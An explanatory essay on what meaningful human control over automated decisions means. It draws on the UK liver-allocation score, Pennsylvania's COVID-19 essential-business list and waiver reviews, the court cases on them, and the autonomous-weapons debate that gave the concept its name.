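# Human Control over Automated Decisions on Life-Saving Resources and Protection

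## What human control over an automated allocation means

Hospitals, power companies, aid agencies and governments often have too little of what people need, such as organs, intensive-care beds, electricity or police protection. Many use written formulas, statistical scores or AI systems to help decide who gets them. People are still involved as designers, clinicians, officials or judges, and lawmakers and ethicists often ask that these people keep "control" over the result. It is not always obvious what that control consists of or who has it.

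When a liver donor dies, a computer program compares the donor's details with the records of everyone on the waiting list. It computes a score for each patient and ranks them. In a hypothetical case, Ruth is ranked first and Daniel second. A coordinator phones Ruth's hospital, a surgeon accepts the offer, and Ruth has her transplant the next morning, while Daniel stays on the waiting list.

People could have changed this at several points. The surgeon could have turned the liver down, but that control was limited because the program would then have offered the liver to Daniel, whatever the surgeon thought of the choice. Years earlier, a committee had chosen what the number should measure, and doctors had decided which diagnoses let a patient onto the list. A manager who found a fault could have switched the program off, and Daniel could have complained afterwards.

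Human control over an automated system is meaningful when a person has the authority, information, time and ability to change what the system does, and others can hold that person responsible for it. A person can have some of these without the others. For example, a surgeon who is offered a liver has the authority to refuse it, but may not know why Ruth ranked above Daniel. The surgeon may also have little time to find out, because a liver keeps only for hours outside the body.

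Ruth's story also contains two kinds of decision, allocation and classification. Allocation means deciding which of several people with a claim receives a resource that cannot go to all of them. Classification means placing a person, business or site in a category that carries a benefit, a duty or a protection. Ruth got onto the waiting list by classification and got the liver by allocation. In practice, the two differ in who loses when somebody corrects a mistake. If an official wrongly refuses to class a shop as essential, the official can reverse that and no other shop has to close. But giving the liver to Daniel would mean Ruth goes without it. The distinction is less clear when being in a category puts people in a queue. Adding a thousand people to a "vulnerable" group, for example, makes everyone in it wait longer unless supplies grow too.

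### Rules, scores and learned models

A fixed rule is an instruction written out in full, such as "offer the liver to the patient with a matching blood group who has waited longest". Anyone with the waiting list can work out the result by hand, and the people in charge can change the result by rewriting the rule.

A statistical score adds up weighted facts about a person. In its simplest form it is S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a measurement, such as age or a blood test result, and each w is its weight. Analysts choose the measurements and a target variable, which is the outcome the score should predict, such as five-year survival. They then estimate the weights from the records of past patients. The weights usually fit on a page, so a clinician who doubts the ranking can see which measurement moved a patient up, though it is harder to see why the past records led to such a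 large weight.

A learned model is also built from past records, but its developers leave far more to the training procedure. It can have millions of adjustable numbers, and a clinician can't read any one of them as "the weight on age". Developers can test how the model behaves, retrain it, or restrict its input data, but they usually can't point to the line that put Ruth first.

Scores and learned models differ in degree, since analysts get a score's weights from data too, and real systems mix these types. A doctor has less control under a one-line rule that nobody on duty may depart from than under an opaque model whose output the doctor is free to ignore. The kind of system does affect control, but mostly through how much information a person has. Their authority and time depend on the institution around the system.

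### Where the phrase comes from

The debate over "meaningful human control" began with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote in a doctrine note that it would be only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be legal. Meanwhile, ministers were promising parliament that weapons would always stay under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, criticised the gap between the two positions. The group pointed out that a promise of human control commits a government to very little, because somebody always sets a few parameters before an autonomous weapon takes off.

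Article 36 therefore asked for more control over each individual attack. The operator needs information about the setting, including why the system suggested that target. A person has to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to amount to more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

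The demands carry over fairly well from a target to a patient. The surgeon would need to know why Ruth came first, actively accept the liver, and answer for accepting it. But the words "over individual attacks" soon dropped out of use. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that without them the phrase might refer to weapon systems as a whole, to their critical functions or to single attacks. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but left its legal force open.

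### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" had spread without much theory behind it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) drew a theory from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone in the grip of a phobia doesn't meet the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing doesn't meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and arrive at two conditions, tracking and tracing, that any system under meaningful human control has to meet.

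Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what the system would do if the facts were different. Let P be "this patient will die within three months without a transplant". A system tracks P if it would report P if P were true, and would not report P if P were false. A run of correct answers doesn't prove that a system tracks P. For example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without fail, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

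A liver score could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the sickest patients in the old records mostly came from one hospital, whose laboratory equipment read slightly high. The score might rely on the equipment's high readings and still rank patients well until the hospital replaced the equipment.

Accurate prediction is only half of tracking. If the committee came to believe that waiting time should count for more, and nobody could change the ranking to match, the system would no longer track the committee's reasons, however good its forecasts were. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers, as well as those of the person at the controls. A ranking that responds to the committee's reasons but not the surgeon's can therefore still count as under human control. It can also be under human control and wrong. In their example,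 a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has control over it and commits a crime.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. For example, a pilot normally defers to an aircraft's collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, and so appears to have little control. But the pilot had a duty to check beforehand whether the cockpit would allow the right action in an emergency. If the pilot skipped that check, responsibility traces back to the omission. If the pilot did everything properly but a designer had misunderstood the system, responsibility traces to the designer. On this view, designers also have a duty to give users a system they can inspect.

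The same person must have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, which is the demanding part of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that they answer for it but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets the condition. The same could happen with Ruth's liver. The statisticians might know that the score is unreliable for rare diseases but expect surgeons to allow for that, while the surgeons know they answer for their patients but assume the statisticians have dealt with rare diseases.

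### Does someone have to decide each case?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think good design, training and institutions can provide control without a person deciding immediately before each act. The international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky disagree in *Programmed to Obey* (2025). They call the term vague and distinguish a broad reading from a narrow one. On the broad reading, human involvement at any stage of a system's life, including its design, is enough. On the narrow reading, which they adopt, an operator must be able to intervene in the actual targeting decision.

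Shany and Shereshevsky think something important is lost when no person can decline to use a power for a reason nobody foresaw. They accept, for the sake of argument, that machines might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, but those laws permit a soldier to kill an enemy without requiring it. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, held his fire when an enemy soldier ran past holding up his trousers.

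This probably applies only partly to livers. When Orwell showed mercy, nobody lost a place in a queue. A surgeon who set the ranking aside out of pity for one patient would take the liver from another, whom the surgeon may never have met. That is a reason to give much of the control over an allocation to people who act earlier and have to consider all the patients at once. The argument for last-minute discretion looks stronger in classification, where an official can often protect one person without removing protection from another. It still has some force for livers, since no committee can know that Ruth has developed a fever tonight.

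In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025), a transport researcher at Delft, tries to fit two kinds of control into one scheme that engineers could use. He draws nine principles from work on weapons, automated driving and health care, including tracking, tracing, backup safeguards and clear roles when a person and a machine share a task. Users and supervisors close to the system's operation have "proximal" control, and designers, regulators and society at large have "distal" control. Users get better at control through experience, while designers and regulators improve it by deliberately changing the system, the training or the rules.

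For medical AI, Calvert suggests deciding in advance whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier has ultimate responsibility for a diagnosis. Doctors would approve each diagnosis before treatment, and the system would alert them when its confidence was low. This checklist is sensible, but it is an illustration and was not tested in a working hospital. Much of the difficulty lies in tracking, which Calvert concedes is harder to fit into the scheme because somebody has to spell out and validate the relevant reasons for each system.

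Calvert also attributes the lack of explicit frameworks in health care to a clear human controller always being in charge of a support system. That seems hasty. A doctor can be formally in charge but have little to go on except the machine's output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept that output even when other available evidence contradicts it, weakens the doctor's control further. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) are more cautious in *Outgrowing the infancy*. They reviewed the health literature, found the concept still in its early stages there, and warned of "MHC-washing", in which people apply the label to a product without changing anything else.

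### Five points of control

"Human control" becomes much less vague when people specify who controls what, and when. A decision right is the recognised authority of a named person or body to make, change or stop a decision. In an automated allocation or classification, people can hold decision rights at five points.

| Point of control | What its holder decides | In the liver case |
|---|---|---|
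| Choosing the goal | What the system should achieve or predict | A committee chooses between urgency, survival and years gained |
| Drawing the categories | Who and what counts, and under which heading | Doctors set the diagnoses that let a patient join the list |
| Deciding or overriding a case | Whether to follow the output for one person | The surgeon accepts or declines the offer for Ruth |
| Suspending the system | Whether to stop using it, or part of it, for all cases | The transplant authority switches the program off and uses another method |
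| Hearing an appeal | Whether a decision was wrong, and what should follow | A panel considers Daniel's complaint |

The goal a committee sets in advance can decide which patient gets an organ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth would live one year without a transplant and six with one, and that Daniel would live four years without and eight with. If the committee wants the longest survival after the operation, Daniel comes first, by eight years to six. If it wants the most years gained, Ruth comes first, by five to four. Both rankings follow from the same predictions, and a surgeon who checked either one would find no error.

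An override is a person's decision to depart from the system's output in one case. Ruth's surgeon has only a narrow power to do this. The surgeon can refuse the liver on her behalf but can't choose who gets it instead or change the system's goal. The committee has authority over the goal and months to think, but it knows nothing about tonight's patients. When a company or a legislator promises "human oversight", they could mean the surgeon's kind of control or the committee's.

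Case-by-case review, however careful, can't help patients whom the categories exclude. A patient whose diagnosis is missing from the list never gets a score, so the surgeon reviewing offers never sees her name and has no decision to override.

Suspension, a decision to stop using the system or part of it for all cases, is a separate power from overriding individual decisions. A surgeon who spots a fault and overrides the ranking ten times has protected ten patients, but surgeons elsewhere still receive offers from the same faulty program. The authority that could stop the program may not hear of the fault unless someone collects those overrides and passes them on. Livers also keep arriving while the program is off, so the right to suspend is hard to use unless someone has kept another allocation method in working order.

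An appeal comes last and, for an organ, usually too late, since no panel can give Daniel the liver that Ruth now has. If the panel may check only whether staff applied the rules correctly, it cannot correct a bad goal. A panel that can send the goal or the categories back for revision could still help Daniel when the next liver is allocated, provided he is well enough to receive it.

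## How essential and non-essential lists are made and challenged

Mistakes in classifying work as essential or non-essential should be easier to correct than mistakes in allocating livers. American governors tested this in the spring of 2020. To slow the spread of COVID-19, most of them decided, often within days, which work could continue in person and which had to stop. Pennsylvania classified work in more detail than almost any other state, and then let closed businesses request exceptions. State auditors and judges later reviewed the results.

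### From advice to order

Most states started from a list by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that protects power grids, water systems and other infrastructure from attack. On 19 March 2020, CISA published a list of "essential critical infrastructure workers" in 14 sectors, including health care, energy, food and financial services, so that lockdowns wouldn't stop them from getting to work. The list was advisory and deliberately broad. Breadth is reasonable in an advisory list because leaving out the technicians who repair ventilators could do serious harm, while an unnecessary entry does little harm as long as someone else decides what to close.

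Governors made that decision. The Pennsylvania Department of the Auditor General's *COVID-19 Business Waiver Request Program* (2021) reprints a count by the consultancy MultiState Associates of what the states had done by 13 April. Nine states had followed CISA's list unchanged, 21 had followed a modified version, 13 had written their own, and seven had issued no stay-at-home order. In the first 30 states, a business that CISA had overlooked could now have to close unless the governor added it.

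Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, wrote his own list. His staff started from the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), a set of codes that federal statisticians use to group businesses. Delaware was the only other state to use these codes. The list worked as a fixed rule, with a table that marked each industry group "yes" or "no", and business owners looked up the group for their firm's main activity. The first table, issued with the closure order on 19 March, covered 306 groups, of which exactly half could stay open. Owners in the other half had to close their premises or risk prosecution.

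Donohue (2020) writes in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf*, a Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruling on the order, that Wolf chose the codes so that similar businesses would get the same treatment. But businesses that look alike in economic statistics can differ a lot in how much people need them, or in how easily their customers infect each other. Food trucks share a code with caterers, so they had to close, although restaurants could still sell takeaway meals. Four food trucks whose applications the auditors examined didn't get permission to trade until 21 April.

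The codes misled massage therapists in the other direction. Their code, 6213, covers "other health care practitioners" and was on the open list, but state officials later told auditors that massage had never been allowed. *Auditor General DePasquale Discovers Inconsistencies, Puzzling Decisions in Business Waiver Process* (2020), an interim report by the Pennsylvania Department of the Auditor General, describes a Philadelphia therapist who looked up his code and stayed open. He learned from a news conference on 2 May that he had been breaking the order.

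In *County of Butler v. Wolf*, the federal judge Stickman (2020) described how a policy team in the governor's office decided which groups of businesses were "life-sustaining". None of the team's members had a medical background, they kept no minutes, and they never wrote down what the term meant. A witness for the governor testified that "the meaning is in some sense determined by what was on the list". Stickman pointed out that this is circular, because businesses were put on the list for being life-sustaining.

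Without a definition, owners had nothing to compare an entry with, so they couldn't show that it was a mistake. Officials who later had to judge unusual businesses had no principle to apply. The lack of a definition also makes it very hard to check tracking, the condition that a system should respond to the relevant human reasons. Wolf's office revised the table nine times by 28 May, with changes to 39 industry groups. Coal mines, laundries and accountants went from closed to open within two days. Dentists went from open to closed on 1 April and back to open on 8 May.

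### Human review at 2,800 requests a day

Between 20 March and 3 April, businesses on the closed list could ask the state's Department of Community and Economic Development for a waiver. The department's managers expected a few thousand requests at most. They got 42,380, an average of about 2,800 a day, according to the news outlet Spotlight PA.

Reviewers read the applicant's description, identified the main activity, and looked it up in the governor's table. If the table already let the business open, they answered "not required". If it didn't, but the business did life-sustaining work or supplied someone who did, they could answer "yes". Otherwise they answered "no", and managers told them to refuse whenever they were in doubt.

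The reviewers ranged from executives to administrative assistants and had no formal training, though they compared notes on daily calls. The team started with about a dozen people and peaked at 63 on one day. Even if 63 had worked every day, each would have had about 45 requests per eight-hour day, or a little over ten minutes per request. The reviewers had the authority to decide, but they had little time and relied mostly on what applicants chose to write. In the applications that state auditors examined, explanations of why the business was life-sustaining ranged from three to 897 words. For 80% of all requests, nobody had to attest that the information was true.

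Reviewers granted 18% of the requests and refused 40%. Another 33% came from businesses that had never needed a waiver. Most of the rest got a standard letter for their industry.

The department later changed at least 523 answers. In 80 of these cases the business could stay open either way. Of the other 443, 322 went from closed to open and 121 from open to closed. That is about 1% of all requests, although the department admitted that its records might have missed some. A changed answer can mean that a second reviewer caught a mistake, so it isn't necessarily a bad sign. But the department had no quality-control team until 24 March, four days in, and generally didn't send out corrections until early May. Reviewers also made some mistakes that were hard to excuse, at first refusing several businesses that clearly said they were making or selling masks, hand sanitiser or other protective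 equipment.

The auditors' best-known finding is that 45 of the 150 cases they sampled had questionable final answers. They picked the sample by hand, looking where they expected trouble, and warned that the results couldn't be projected onto all 42,380 requests. They took 114 applications from those with changed answers and 36 from nine trades that mostly had to close. They accepted every answer in 31 cases. In another 72, they questioned the first answer but accepted the last one, and two businesses apparently never got an answer. The department broadly conceded 11 of the 45 questioned final answers and disputed or did not comment on the rest.

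The interim report is a better guide to consistency, because the auditors counted every applicant in five trades.

| Trade | Businesses that applied | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet groomers | 495 | 488 | 99% |
| Hair salons | 506 | 497 | 98% |
| Notaries | 223 | 202 | 91% |
| Massage therapists | 126 | 110 | 87% |
| Garden centres | 236 | 177 | 75% |

These figures include corrections, and they don't count a few businesses with conflicting answers as refused. Reviewers ended up almost unanimous about groomers and salons, for which the guidance was clear early on. They split over garden centres, for which they had no specific guidance until 1 April, and over massage therapists, whose code was misleading. Some of the variation probably reflects real differences between businesses, since a garden centre might also do landscaping, which the state allowed. But much of the inconsistency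 seems to have come from the rules reviewers had to use.

### Magic words and missing names

Eugene DePasquale, the auditor general who began the audit, thought that wording greatly affected who got a waiver. TribLive's *Auditor general* reports him as saying that businesses that used buzzwords such as "life-sustaining" seemed to win approval more often. The evidence for that phrase is thin. The auditors published no approval rates with and without it, and it must have appeared in a great many applications, because applicants had to explain on the form how they met the definition of life-sustaining.

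According to the final audit, some pet groomers got a favourable first answer after mentioning that they also sold pet food, as did some massage therapists after mentioning that they treated health workers. Other businesses doing the same work may have been refused because they left such details out. Reviewers were right to consider these details, since serving a hospital was a legitimate ground for a waiver. But they had little time to check whether claims were true, and a massage therapist who treated a few nurses might, once approved, reopen to everyone.

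The department replied that most of the apparent inconsistencies were "based more on perception than reality". For example, a florist who delivered to customers' homes could get a waiver, while one who offered kerbside pickup could not, and the difference looked arbitrary to outsiders. The auditors accepted this explanation for some cases, but said that in others, businesses had asked to provide the same service in the same way and received different answers. The department's managers also said that claims about serving health workers became more common over time and that reviewers grew sceptical of them. Their scepticism was sensible, but it meant that an early applicant could get a waiver by making a claim that reviewers would reject a week later.

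Applicants who disagreed with an answer had no formal appeal. Many applied again. One business in York County sent five applications with slightly different justifications and received two approvals, two refusals and one "not required". Others asked a state legislator or a lobbyist to write on their behalf. The auditors examined this correspondence and found no sign that it had unduly influenced the answers, though it may have sped some of them up. Six of the businesses in their sample had a refusal reversed after such an email, four of them within four days.

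It is also unclear who had the authority to decide. Department officials suggested to auditors that the governor's office had changed some of their decisions, according to WITF's *Audit faults Wolf's business shutdown waiver program* (2020). This was impossible to confirm from the department's records. Reviewers didn't have to give reasons, and when someone changed an answer, the new one overwrote the old. The first reviewer's name was missing for 20,681 applications, and the field for a second reviewer was blank in more than 99% of them. The department's managers said that every application had received a second look, but the auditors could not confirm this. After the audit, DePasquale's successor, Timothy DeFoor, still couldn't say who in the department had decided which businesses could open, as the Pennsylvania Manufacturers' Association's *Audit complete, mystery still surrounds flawed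 business waiver process* (2021) reported. The association is a business lobby that had opposed the shutdown, but DeFoor made the remark at a press conference.

Human reviewers decided these cases and had the power to say yes, but they didn't have meaningful human control by the definition used here. They lacked time and information, and afterwards nobody could hold most of them responsible for a particular answer.

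### Does the state owe a business a hearing?

*Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* began five days after the closure order. The petitioners included a candidate's campaign committee, an estate agent and a golf course. They argued that the state owed them notice and a hearing before putting them on the closed list.

Donohue, writing for the Pennsylvania Supreme Court on 13 April 2020, used a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court case. Judges weigh the private interest, the risk of a wrong decision together with the value of extra safeguards, and the state's interest, including the administrative burden. Whether the state must hold a hearing before acting depends largely on whether it is able to. Donohue concluded that it wasn't, because hearing every business on the closed list would have delayed the order by "weeks, months, or even years" while the virus spread.

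The state's lawyers had gone further, arguing that the state owed these businesses no procedure before or after closure. Donohue rejected that argument, so the waiver programme had to serve in place of a hearing. The court decided that the programme was adequate, according to the Network for Public Health Law's case summary, *Friends of DeVito v. Wolf*.

That seems generous to the state, because the department had stopped taking applications ten days before the ruling. The governor's office had moved dentists to the closed list on 1 April, which gave them only until 3 April to apply. The estate agent, Kathy Gregory, said she couldn't apply at all, because she worked through a broker who had closed the office and wouldn't ask for a waiver. The argument for skipping a hearing in an emergency is strong, but it depends on people getting a real chance to object soon afterwards.

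Five months later Stickman ruled the other way in *County of Butler v. Wolf*, a suit whose plaintiffs included hair salons, drive-in cinemas and an appliance shop. He applied the most lenient of the usual constitutional tests, whether the closures had a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and held that they failed it. The appliance shop, R.W. McDonald & Sons, estimated that it had lost about $300,000 in revenue while Walmart and Home Depot went on selling the same goods. Stickman also objected that officials had shut down the waiver process because of its backlog, going "from a slowed process to no process", even though the table kept changing. In his view, even in an emergency the state had to tell people how it would classify them and let them contest mistakes.

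The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put Stickman's ruling on hold in October 2020. In August 2021 it vacated the judgment as moot, because the orders had expired and Pennsylvania's voters had since cut back the governor's emergency powers. The appeal judges never decided whether the list was arbitrary, or whether businesses had no safeguards left once the waiver process ended, as Goldstein Law Partners had argued in a supporting brief. Stickman's criticisms of the list are still worth reading, but they are not legally binding.

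### What counts as comparable

Salons and golf courses could challenge the rules only as irrational. Congregations could seek stricter review because the US Constitution specifically protects religious exercise. Their cases led the US Supreme Court to work out which activities a state has to treat alike.

In May 2020, in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, the US Supreme Court voted five to four to leave California's limit on church attendance in place. Whether the limit looked discriminatory depended on which activities the justices compared with church services. Chief Justice John Roberts compared services with concerts, lectures and cinemas, where large groups sit close together for a long time, and which faced similar or stricter limits. In dissent, Brett Kavanaugh compared them with supermarkets, offices and hair salons, which didn't have the same cap.

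In November 2020, after Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a new Supreme Court majority sided with the congregations in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*. New York had limited religious services to 10 people in its worst-hit zones but set no limit for businesses it called essential, including acupuncturists and campsites. *Tandon v. Newsom*, in April 2021, turned the majority's view into a general test. Two activities are comparable if they pose similar risks to the interest the government says it is protecting, whatever people's reasons for gathering. If a state treats any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise, it must meet the strictest standard of justification, even if it treats other secular activities just as badly.

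California therefore couldn't limit prayer meetings in private homes to three households while letting more people mix in shops, salons and restaurants. Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the natural comparison was with other gatherings in private homes, which faced the same limit.

The *Tandon* test makes it harder to draw up an essential list, because the list sorts activities by how much people need them, while the test sorts them by how likely people are to infect each other. People need supermarkets more than cinemas in a pandemic, but that need doesn't lower the risk of infection. A state can no longer rely on need alone to put worship and an equally risky activity in different classes, though it can still do so for most other activities.

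### The same list with a new purpose

CISA had shifted its focus towards risk in August 2020 for practical reasons. Early versions of its list were meant to get essential workers past restrictions and into their workplaces. By version 4.0 most of them could get to work, so CISA turned to whether they could work safely. It added groups such as school staff, whom it had left out earlier because it assumed their workplaces would be closed. It also advised employers to sort workers by risk, based on factors such as whether they worked indoors, how close they stood to other people, how long each contact lasted and whether age or illness made them vulnerable.

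In *Advisory Memorandum on Ensuring Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers' Ability to Work*, CISA's acting director, Wales (2020), reissued the same version of the list in December. He wrote that officials could still use it to decide who may travel to work, and could also use it to help decide who should get scarce vaccines first.

A list made to decide who may keep working may be badly suited to deciding who is vaccinated first, because vaccine doses, unlike permission to work, can run out. A power-station engineer who works alone has a strong claim to get through a roadblock but a much weaker claim to an early dose. Wales left such distinctions to state and local officials and told them to use their own judgment.

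### If software applied the list

Officials drew all of these lines. Wolf's policy staff wrote the table, and human reviewers decided most of the exceptions, with a little help from software. From late March, the department's database searched applications for words connected with medicine, food, defence and similar industries, and put the matches at the front of the queue. Another keyword search picked out industries such as construction, whose applicants got a standard letter instead of an individual answer. At least two hair salons received the construction letter, and the department told the auditors that the keyword software may have caused errors of this kind.

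Applying the table requires only a lookup, and a program would probably have done it more consistently than dozens of reviewers. One construction company asked to renovate a communications provider's installations at three sites and gave the same justification each time, but received two refusals and one approval. A program with fixed rules gives the same answer to identical requests. It could also have kept a record of the application, the version of the table and every answer in order.

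The biggest gain might have come when the guidance was revised, because staff could have rerun every past application against the new table the same day and written to the businesses whose answers had changed. The auditors recommended an immediate review of this kind for any future programme.

Mistakes in the table would have remained, with no reviewer to notice them. A lookup would have closed every food truck and let every massage therapist work.

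Exceptions are harder to automate. A language model could process 42,380 justifications far faster than the reviewers did, but its developers would need to define "life-sustaining", which the policy team never managed to do. They could instead train a model on the reviewers' past answers. That model would predict the reviewers' usual decisions, including their reactions to a mention of health workers, and applicants would soon learn which phrases worked. With either approach, someone would still have to check applicants' claims, such as whether the groomer really sold pet food.

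In Pennsylvania, dividing the work between software and reviewers would probably have worked better than full automation. Reviewers decided that a third of the applications (14,168) came from businesses that had never needed a waiver. If even half of these businesses had learned from an online lookup that they could open before applying, reviewers would have had about 7,000 fewer requests to read, and some reviewers could have heard appeals.

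## How a score decides who is offered a donated organ

The doctors and statisticians who redesigned the UK's liver allocation wanted each liver to go to the patient who would gain the most life from it, and they wrote a formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, to find that patient. In practice, the formula ranked many young patients below older ones who were no sicker, and for about three years it hardly ever selected people with liver cancer.

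### Choosing benefit over need

Before 2018 the UK's transplant centres shared out livers region by region, mainly according to how sick each patient was. They measured this with UKELD, a fairly simple formula based on a few blood tests. In November 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation, set up a working group to compare alternatives for non-emergency adult patients. According to NHSBT's October 2025 allocation policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation*, the group had to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list.

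The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the NHS considered for allocating livers: need, utility and benefit. If need comes first, the sickest patients get livers first and fewer people die waiting, but some recipients won't live long after the operation. If utility comes first, livers go to the people likely to live longest afterwards. They tend to be less sick, so more of the sickest die waiting. Benefit is a compromise that ranks patients by how much longer they would live with a transplant than without one. The charity calls it the hardest of the three to check. Doctors can predict who is likely to die without a transplant, but they find it difficult to predict how long someone will live after one.

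The working group recommended benefit in November 2014, and the new national scheme started on 20 March 2018.

### Two predictions and a subtraction

When a liver becomes available, a program makes two predictions for each patient who might receive it:

Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both predictions stop at five years, or about 1,826 days. "Expected days alive" is the sum of the patient's chances of being alive on each of those days. A patient certain to live for exactly five years would therefore get the same 1,826 as one certain to live for forty.

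The statisticians estimated the chances with Cox regression, a standard method for survival data. It starts with a baseline curve B(t), the chance that a reference patient is still alive on day t. It then adjusts the curve for each patient with a weighted sum like the one in any statistical score:

chance of being alive on day t = B(t)^exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A higher sum makes the curve fall faster. A doctor can read each weight off a page but can't easily work out a patient's score from them, because the program uses separate curves for life with the donated liver and life without it, and separate models for patients with and without cancer.

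At its launch the score used 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor. The October 2025 policy lists 16 about the recipient and six about the donor. Twelve of the recipient facts apply to everyone: age, type of liver disease, year of joining the list, five blood measurements, and whether the patient needs kidney support, is in hospital, has had abdominal surgery or has fluid in the abdomen. The other four apply only to patients with liver cancer: hepatitis C, the number of tumours, the size of the largest one, and the highest level of a protein that tumours often produce.

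The donor factors are age, cause of death, diabetes, blood-group match, whether the liver can be split between two people, and whether the donor died by brain death or after the heart stopped. The last factor currently has no effect because only livers from brain-dead donors are scored.

A patient's rank also depends on routine paperwork. NHSBT's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* explains that transplant centres must keep sending up-to-date information so that the program can rank patients correctly. If a patient has got worse since the last update, the score won't reflect it.

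### From the donor to the phone call

NHSBT offers a liver from a brain-dead adult to several groups before anyone the score ranks. Super-urgent patients, such as people whose livers have suddenly failed, come first, in an order based on blood group and time on the list. Patients with hepatoblastoma, a childhood liver cancer, come next, along with a few other groups, including children for whom doctors have formally agreed priority. NHSBT adds points to these patients' records to put them in the right place in the order. Patients who also need an intestine, heart or lung follow.

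If the liver is suitable for splitting, centres that treat children and small adults can then claim part of it. Once they find a suitable child, the split must go ahead, even if an adult further down the list needs the whole liver.

The program only then considers the other adults, starting with a random draw. The draw has a 90% chance of picking the list of people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, who are ranked by benefit score, and a 10% chance of picking the list of people with "variant syndromes", who are ranked by waiting time. One patient with a variant syndrome, whose account appears in a statement from several charities, itched so badly that sleep was almost impossible. A condition like that can ruin someone's life without being likely to kill them soon, so a score based on survival would rarely put them first. NHSBT based the 10% on the share of new patients with these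 syndromes. Of the 4,910 livers that reached this stage in the first seven and a half years, excluding the first wave of COVID-19, 491 (exactly 10%) went to the variant list.

On the main list, the program leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms. Patients with blood group A come last for a group O liver, whatever their score. The program calculates scores to five decimal places, and a difference of one in the last place is less than a second of predicted life. If two patients still tie, the one with the lower registration number goes first.

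NHSBT then offers the liver for the named patient, and the centre has 45 minutes to answer. If seven named patients in a row turn it down because of the donor or the organ, NHSBT offers it to every centre at once.

### Why a five-year limit favours older patients

In 2024, researchers in Edinburgh found that a score based on years gained favoured older patients, although one would expect it to favour the young. They used the records of patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed between 2002 and 2023, supplemented with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over were as sick as those aged 25 to 49, with a median UKELD score of 56 in each group, but the older patients' median benefit score was almost twice as high.

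The first three rows of the table use the medians from that study. The other rows use invented numbers to show the effect a longer horizon could have.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year limit: with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Five-year limit: without one | 263 days | 861 days |
| **Difference** | **1,336 days** | **712 days** |
| Twenty-year limit (invented): with a transplant | 9 years | 15 years |
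| Twenty-year limit (invented): without one | 1 year | 4 years |
| **Difference** | **8 years** | **11 years** |

The actual median scores were 1,317 and 706, slightly below these differences, because the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median of the differences.

With a transplant, both groups come close to the five-year ceiling on survival, and the gap between them is only 26 days. Without one, the gap is 598 days, so about 96% of the older patients' advantage comes from how soon they would die without a new liver. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the system mostly measures need. Yet its designers replaced the old system largely to take survival after transplant into account.

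With a twenty-year limit, the younger patient in the table could move ahead. But if that patient could expect only 11 years after the operation, the gain would be seven years and the older patient would stay first. The order depends on how long people live after a transplant, and the designers had little data on that beyond five years. They chose the five-year limit because follow-up data for that period was readily available.

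Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that no one under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh results support the weaker claim that many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60, which means very severe disease, before an offer became likely. For some older patients, an offer could become likely with a UKELD score below 49, the minimum for joining the list.

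### A moral choice inside a technical one

Choosing the target variable also settled how much a young person's future should count, which is not only a statistical question. Under a five-year limit, the score gives no weight to a 30-year-old's life after 35.

Narayanan and colleagues think a score's output usually matters more to its fairness than its inputs, though they say people tend to focus on the inputs and argue about whether to include age. Both matter here, because age helps the model predict that an older patient will die sooner without a transplant, and the cap on the output excludes most of what a younger patient would gain later.

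There is still a reasonable case for the ranking. Someone with less than nine months to live can't wait for the next liver, while someone with more than two years might get several more chances. Before the scheme, older patients on the list died at a higher rate than younger ones, but afterwards the rates evened out. Scoring patients on survival over a longer period would also require less reliable predictions and put older patients at a disadvantage in almost every comparison.

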